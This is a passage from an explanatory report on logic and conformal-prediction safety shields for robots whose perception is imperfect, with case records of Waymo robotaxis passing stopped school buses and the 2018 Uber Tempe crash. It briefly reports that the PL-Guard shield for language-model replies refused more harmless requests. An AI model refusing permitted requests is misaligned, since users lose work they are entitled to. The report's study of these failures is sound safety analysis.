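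Ascari and colleagues assume that the rules are correct and the sensor readings are noise-free. With a real detector, the product of the per-step probabilities would have the same weakness as belief tracking over reward machine states. If a coat stand has a 0.3 probability of being a person, the product for ten steps past it at full speed is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, but the chance of obeying the rule is 70% because all ten steps involve the same object.

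In *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chatterji and Acar (2024) gave each agent its own shield to enforce norms of cooperation. In one game on a 5 by 5 grid, two agents can harvest plants alone for a small reward or catch a stag together for a large one, and an agent that tries to catch the stag alone receives a penalty. Without shields, they caught an average of 0.09 stags per episode. A weak shield, which required them to hunt only when both were beside the stag, raised the average to 12.8. A strong shield, which also made them walk to the stag and wait for each other, raised it to 77.3.

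This is good evidence that a shield can establish a social norm that agents wouldn't learn on their own. The simulator supplied exact facts about where the stag and the other agent were, so perception wasn't tested. Some of the shields for the simpler games used no sensors and just ruled out one action.

### A detector that is confidently wrong

Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state. They measure safety by the probabilities the program computes from the detector's outputs, so the guarantee doesn't cover the detector's errors.

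Suppose the second hospital dims its lights, and the detector assigns a probability of only 0.01 to the presence of a nurse who is standing in shadow. The program then rates full speed as 99% safe. The shield lowers the probability of full speed from 80% to 79.8%, so the robot's real chance of obeying the rule rises from 20% to 20.2%, which satisfies the theorem but leaves the nurse hardly any safer.

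None of the three studies tested sensors on images that looked different from their training images. Yang and colleagues did change how often fires appeared, perhaps unintentionally. They trained the fire sensors on random pictures with 30 fires among 225 cells, then used them in Pacman, where only one or two fires move about. The fires looked the same in both settings, so this change was much easier to handle than a dark corridor would be.

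General caution can also block harmless behavior. *PL-Guard* (2026) applies the same kind of ProbLog reasoning to a language model's replies, with a network estimating which policy predicates hold. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, it let through far fewer unsafe replies than a language-model judge but refused more of the harmless requests. *The Constitutional Controller* (2025) combines logical rules with a learned model of an agent's doubts about its own abilities. This could help where the doubts are well founded, but a doubt model trained in bright corridors might be wrong in dim ones.

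### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction doesn't assume that the detector's probabilities are right. It uses labelled examples to find out how low the probability of the correct answer tends to fall, and then keeps every answer above a threshold. For the "near" detector and a tolerated error rate α, the procedure is:

1. Collect n labelled images that the detector was not trained on.
2. Give each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer.
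3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it q.
4. For a new image, keep every answer whose probability is at least 1 − q. These answers form the prediction set.

Suppose α is 0.2 and nine images have the invented scores 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.62 and 0.81. Then k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.62, and an answer needs a probability of at least 0.38 to be in the set. If the detector gives "near" a probability of 0.05, the set contains only "not near". At 0.4 it contains both answers, and at 0.9 it contains only "near". A shield that allows an action only if it is safe under every answer in the set permits full speed in the first case and blocks it in the other two.

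The set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the detector is. This is because a new image's score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so it falls in the first k places with probability at least k/(n + 1). This requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new images is equally probable. Independent images from one building are exchangeable, but images from a bright building followed by images from a dim one are not. For the nurse in the shadow, with her probability of 0.01, the set contains only "not near", and nothing in it indicates a problem.

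The guarantee is also an average over all images, and only 2% of those from the quiet night route show somebody near, so a robot that never slows down there could still meet a 95% guarantee. The engineers can avoid this by calibrating only on images in which somebody is near. "Near" is then in the set for at least 1 − α of such images. This guarantee still holds after a frequency shift, in which people become rarer or more common, as long as they look the same.

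### A conformal shield on a taxiway

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield on prediction sets. In their simulation, a small wheeled robot stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimates the robot's state from each camera image, choosing among 15 combinations of five sideways positions and three headings. The researchers first computed a shield that assumes perfect perception and allows an action if the robot could then keep its risk of failure over the next few steps below a limit. The conformal shield allows an action only if the first shield allows it for every state in the prediction set.

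They calibrated the sets on 15% of 5,500 images and computed what would happen over up to 30 steps. The robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far with the conformal shield than with a shield that uses only the network's single best guess. But raising the guarantee from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the sets larger, which more often left the robot stuck because no action was safe for all the states in the set. The robot completed its run more often with the conformal shield than with the best-guess shield at 95%, but less often at the higher levels.

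A robot that is stuck could take another picture, stop, or call a human operator, though the study doesn't model any of these. The corridor robot can't get stuck under the speed rule alone, because going slowly is always allowed. It could get stuck under the doorway rule if its current position and every position it can reach might count as blocking.

The 95% applies only to images like those used for calibration, a limitation Scarbro and colleagues acknowledge. A shielded robot visits different positions from one that moves or is placed at random, which is a policy-induced shift like the one Dixit and colleagues encountered. Scarbro and colleagues suggest recalibrating repeatedly on data from the shielded robot, but leave to future work whether that restores the guarantee. Their computation also treats errors at different steps as independent, as Badithela and colleagues' model does.

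*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) handles the change of policy by estimating how often the detector produces each output in each true state. If these rates depend only on the state, it doesn't matter which policy collected the data. The method gives each rate an interval that contains the true value with a stated confidence. For example, if a detector missed 5 of 100 people, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 2% to 11%, and the shield has to be safe for every rate in that range. On four benchmarks, the method was most useful where a shield based on single estimates was too optimistic and one that considered every possible state was too crude. New lighting would still invalidate the intervals, because the same state would then produce different error rates.

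### Guarantees for whole runs and for shifted settings

A 95% guarantee per image is weak protection over a run of 200 steps. One solution is to calibrate on larger units. In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), a robot builds a map of labelled cells as it moves. Each calibration example is an entire environment, scored to cover the mapping errors along any path the robot might take. The resulting label sets contain the true label of every mapped cell throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α.

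This deals with both persistent errors and policy-induced shift, but the new environment has to come from the same distribution as the calibration environments. The second hospital would therefore have to be a typical member of the same group as the calibration hospitals. A 95% guarantee also requires at least 19 calibration environments, because k exceeds n for any smaller n, so the engineers would need fully labelled maps of 19 hospitals.

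*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the idea directly to temporal logic and allows for distribution shift. It uses signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for measured quantities that gives each formula a numerical margin as well as a truth value. For "always stay at least 1.5 metres from people", the margin is the smallest distance during the run minus 1.5. The score for a run is the predicted margin minus the true one. If calibration gives q = 0.3 metres, a predicted margin of 0.5 implies a true margin of at least 0.2 at the chosen confidence. Since each run gives a single score, errors within a run can be correlated in any way. The errors in the paper come from predicting future movements, but errors in detected distances could enter the score in the same way.

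In robust conformal prediction, engineers assume a limit on how much the distribution of scores has shifted, and calibrate more strictly to allow for it. In the simplest version, they assume that the probability of any range of scores changes by at most δ. Coverage then falls by at most δ, so engineers who want 90% coverage when δ = 5% calibrate for 95%. When δ = 10%, they would have to calibrate for 100%, which makes the guarantee useless because the set then contains every possible answer. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines robust conformal prediction with generative models to plan in changed environments.

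δ is hard to choose. Unlabelled photographs show how much the building's appearance has changed, but a glossy floor makes the new photographs almost completely distinguishable from the old ones even if the detector finds people just as well. A δ based on the images would therefore be far too high to use, and one based on the scores requires labels. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) needs no calibration data from a new environment, provided that the environment looks similar to earlier ones. However, it calibrates uncertainty about how a vehicle will move over the ground ahead, not about whether a predicate holds, and the dim hospital might not look similar enough.

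### What each remedy needs from the second hospital

| Remedy | Needed from the new site | Suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic shield with the old detector | nothing | uncertainty that the detector expresses correctly | a confidently wrong detector |
| Old threshold, calibrated on "near" images only | nothing | frequency shift | appearance and meaning shift |
| Shift-robust threshold | an assumed limit, perhaps informed by unlabelled images | small appearance shifts | the limit is hard to justify |
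| New threshold | labelled images | all three kinds of shift | a poor detector makes the robot slow almost everywhere |
| Asking during the run | a person who can answer | doubtful cases, including disputed uses of a word | no question when the detector is sure |

Labelled images from the new site are the most dependable remedy, and setting a threshold takes few of them. Suppose the engineers photograph 59 separate encounters in which somebody is near, and choose a threshold that keeps "near" in the set for all of them. They can then be 95% confident that "near" will be in the set for at least 95% of such encounters. With 19 encounters, the average coverage is 95%, but one such calibration in twenty would have a true coverage below about 85%. Consecutive frames of the same nurse count as one encounter.

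Recalibration corrects the stated error rate but does not improve the detector. If one person in ten stands in shadow and gets a probability of 0.01, the threshold has to fall to about 0.01 to reach 95% coverage. The set will then contain "near" for most pictures of an empty corridor, and the robot will move slowly all night. To make the robot both fast and safe, the engineers have to retrain the detector, which takes more labels. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) reduces the labelling by keeping the safety rules fixed and learning their predicates from verdicts on whole rules or from partial labels. Learning from verdicts alone could reintroduce the reasoning shortcuts that Marconato and colleagues found.

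The robot collects unlabelled images with almost no extra effort as it drives around. These images can show that the building looks different and that the detector outputs "near" more often, but they contain no information about what the rehabilitation staff call blocking.

A person who answers questions during the run can supply that, as remote staff already do for some driverless vehicles. The robot can ask when the prediction set contains both "blocking" and "not blocking", or when the detectors in BEARS disagree. But it won't ask if a detector confidently applies the first hospital's meaning of "blocking" to a gap too narrow for a wheelchair, because the prediction set will then contain only one answer.

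The answers are also an unsuitable sample for recalibration, because they come only from images the detector was unsure about. The engineers would have to add questions about randomly chosen scenes, including ones where the detector is certain. If the robot asks about one randomly chosen doorway on each delivery, 60 deliveries yield 60 labels that show how the local staff apply the predicate, and some may come from cases the shield would never have flagged.

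## Records from deployed vehicles

Driverless taxis already have to follow norms that no researcher chose for an experiment. One of the shortest is that a driver must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, the hinged stop sign on the side of the bus. All 50 US states have such a law, according to the federal regulator cited in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). In LTL:

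G ( active(bus) → ¬ passing(car, bus) )

Here active(bus) means that the bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The formula needs no memory and hardly changes from city to city, though some details vary. For example, many states, including Texas, let oncoming drivers keep going if a physical barrier separates them from the bus, which adds a predicate about the road. In 2025 and 2026, cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, repeatedly broke this norm in Atlanta and Austin, even though few norms should be easier to transfer to a new place.

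### Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached a stopped school bus from the right. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out, and a second arm extended at the front. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove along the bus's entire left side, past the stop arm.

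This account comes from *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice with which the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

The Austin school district counted 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles between the first day of school, 19 August, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In one of them, the car went by while a student was still in the road, according to the district's letter cited in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while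 students were getting on and off buses, and told CBS News that the company refused. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on the regulator's behalf whether it had paused operations during those times, had a software fix, and would file a recall.

### A wrong verdict about being in the way

Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives the company's explanation:

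1. The car slows or stops for the bus.
2. The software predicts what the bus and other road users intend to do. A release dated 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, had changed the method of prediction.
3. From these predictions, the software concludes that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car drives on so as not to be in the way.

On this account, the car had detected the bus and probably its signals too, since it had begun to yield. The error was in another predicate, impeding(car, vehicle), which belongs to a second norm, "do not hold up priority vehicles". The software then gave the second norm precedence over the first. The corridor robot faces the same kind of conflict when a visitor walks up to it in a doorway, but in Waymo's case the norms did not actually conflict, because a bus loading children isn't trying to get past anyone.

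The remedy, installed between 5 and 17 November, stopped the software from ranking getting out of the way above staying put for a school bus with active signals. Waymo mentions "other enhancements" around school buses but does not specify whether the false judgments about impeding have stopped. They may still occur without affecting what the vehicle does when a school bus is loading.

The sequence also qualifies one claimed advantage of explicit rules, that engineers can replace a faulty detector without changing anything else. According to Waymo, the software already had the feature for getting out of the way, and the trouble began only when engineers changed the predictions that fed into it. The buses looked the same as before, but the new predictions made the existing priority of one norm over another dangerous. Waymo has not published how its software represents either norm, so the software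 may not contain explicit formulas. Any system that computes several norms from shared predictions would carry the same risk, and engineers who update one component would need to retest every rule that depends on it.

The explanation doesn't cover all the violations. Waymo ties 12 citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 violations must have had some other cause. *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that the Atlanta district counted six cases starting in May, three months before the release identified in the recall as the cause.

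### Light patterns

Nothing in the recall's explanation concerns how a bus looks. After the fix, however, Waymo and the Austin district jointly collected data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to a company statement quoted in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

Neither the district nor Waymo has said that a car misread any particular lamp. Waymo's engineers presumably collected the light patterns because they suspected that some are harder to recognise than others, though they may have wanted only to rule this out. If the cars had learned "active" from other makes of bus, the different look of Austin's buses would be an appearance shift.

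To rule it out, the recordings would have to cover many buses, because lamps can look different at dawn, in rain or behind a truck. For example, if a detector read the lamps correctly on 20 randomly chosen buses, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 14% of buses.

Meanwhile, the cars continued to pass school buses, and the district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

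### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The best-documented of the later incidents happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructs it from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

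An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people advise the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

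The car's perception was at least partly right, since it stopped when the drivers around it did not. Its software also flagged the case as doubtful and referred it to a worker, as the corridor robot would with a doorway it wasn't sure about. The worker gave the wrong answer, and the NTSB hasn't determined why. The public account does not include the images the worker saw or how long the worker had to look at them. A single still could have caught the flashing lamps while they were off, though the stop arms should have been visible. The worker may also have misread the scene or pressed the wrong button.

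The error is harder to trace because the question combines two predicates, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, so "No" could mean that either one is false. If the worker had answered two separate questions, the log would show which answer was wrong.

There is a planning question here as well, because the software could have treated the answer as one more uncertain label. Suppose the car's own detector gave active signals a probability of 0.9, and that remote workers get 2% of such questions wrong. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

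0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A shield that required a 95% chance of obeying the rule would have kept the car where it was. If the detector had started at 0.5, the same answer would have brought the probability down to 0.02 and the car could have gone. Both figures assume that the worker's mistakes are independent of the detector's, which is doubtful if the worker sees the same blurred image. Neither the NTSB nor Waymo has said what probability the detector gave, or whether the software can overrule a remote worker.

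NHTSA had asked Waymo about this almost six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December. The agency first asked about the role of remote assistance and the criteria by which the software or a remote worker decides that a car may go past a stopped school bus. Later in the request, it asked how Waymo detects and classifies stopped buses and how the company designs the screen that remote workers use.

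A system that inferred the norm from the behavior of nearby drivers, as in the implicit approach to norms, would have seen four of the five human drivers pass the bus before the answer came. Such bad examples do not affect an explicit rule, but in this case somebody still had to say whether the rule applied.

### Before and after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The query is meant to establish why. Opening it does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

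The counts published by the two school districts point the other way.

| | Up to 17 November 2025 | From then to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 | 7 |
| Atlanta | 6 | up to 3 |

The seven Austin violations are one that the district counted as its 20th on 1 December, three later that month, one each on 12 and 14 January, and one on 25 March. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives the December dates, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) covers the 25 March violation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a total of nine for Atlanta by late January.

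That makes 25 incidents before the fix and about ten after it. If most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, the agency must either know of at least 16 later ones that are missing from these counts or have left out some of the earlier ones. The filing doesn't show which. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, reports that the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district and marks the total as confidential.

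Waymo said in January that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. The Austin figures neither confirm nor refute this. The district recorded 19 violations in the 13 weeks before the fix was complete, or about 1.5 a week. It recorded six in the next eight weeks, perhaps five of which were in term time, so the rate was about 1.2 per week of term. If the fix had changed nothing, a drop at least this large would still occur by chance more than one time in three.

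The later violations also don't prove that the repair of the recalled fault failed. At least seven of the earlier violations had other causes, and at that rate about three more would have followed in five weeks of school even after a perfect repair, compared with the six the district recorded. With numbers this small, the fix may have worked only partly, or the other causes may have become more common. In the 12 January case, the violation followed a wrong answer from a remote worker, which a change of precedence between norms would not prevent.

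In November 2026, Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The pass on 25 March is consistent with this if "since March" means from April on, or if that pass brought no citation. The claim covers about 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holidays. At one violation a week, about 20 violations would be expected, so a true count of zero violations would be strong evidence that something had improved, provided that the cars kept working near schools at the same hours and the cameras kept running. It would not show what had improved, which could be the detection of lamps, the precedence between norms, or the instructions for remote workers.

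### Citations as a measure of violations

A citation depends on several stages of detection. According to FOX 7 Austin, cameras on Austin school buses record passing vehicles, and a program flags apparent violations. Staff at a contractor called Bus Patrol then filter the footage, and the school district's police make the final decision. Each stage can miss a violation, and buses without cameras record none. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the videos therefore show only a small share of the violations. The recall report describes a violation that no citation would reveal. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on before a bus had retracted its stop arm, and the company found out only through its own monitoring.

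The number of chances to break the rule is even less clear. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted by Blad, cited "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", but that figure doesn't show how many of the buses had stopped and switched on their signals. NHTSA asked Waymo how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a count needed to calculate a violation rate.

Comparing Waymo with human drivers also requires knowing what share of the traffic that met stopped buses was Waymo's. By mid-January, the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles that school year, 24 of them to Waymo, or about one in 290. Waymo's cars broke the rule more than three times as often as the average vehicle if they made up 0.1% of that traffic, but only about a third as often if they made up 1%.

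A police official in Austin offered another comparison, telling FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received one such violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with individual drivers this way is unfair because its total comes from many cars. But those cars run the same software, so they all share any fault in it until engineers change it. A person who pays a 300-dollar fine may look harder for the next bus, while the fleet's handling of buses will not improve unless somebody at Waymo finds out what went wrong.

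### A second-by-second record from Tempe

An older crash shows how much more investigators can learn when they have the software's labels. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's 2019 final report reconstructs what the software computed at each moment.

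The car's radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. In the seconds that followed, the software switched back and forth several times between classifying her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The changing labels affected the path the software predicted for her. It treated an object classed as "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Whenever the class changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the software never combined her successive positions into a path across it. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. It then delayed braking for one second,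 as Uber had designed it to do because false alarms were making the car brake hard unnecessarily.

For a rule such as "do not drive into a person's path", the decisive predicate is whether the two paths will meet. Evaluating it requires a correct class and a history of positions, and here the system erased the history each time it changed the class. A detector that settled early on one wrong label and kept the track might have predicted her path better than one that kept changing the label. An accuracy score computed image by image would not measure this difference.

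The Tempe record also shows different kinds of failure. The unstable classification was a perception error, the discarded history was a prediction error, and the one-second delay was a planning decision. The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the probable cause was that the safety driver, who was there to take over, had been looking at her phone. It named Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

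For the school bus incidents, NHTSA has asked Waymo for similar material, including video synchronised with the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, and additional views of perception where needed to explain a decision. These records could show, for each pass, whether the software had judged "active" correctly when the car began to move.
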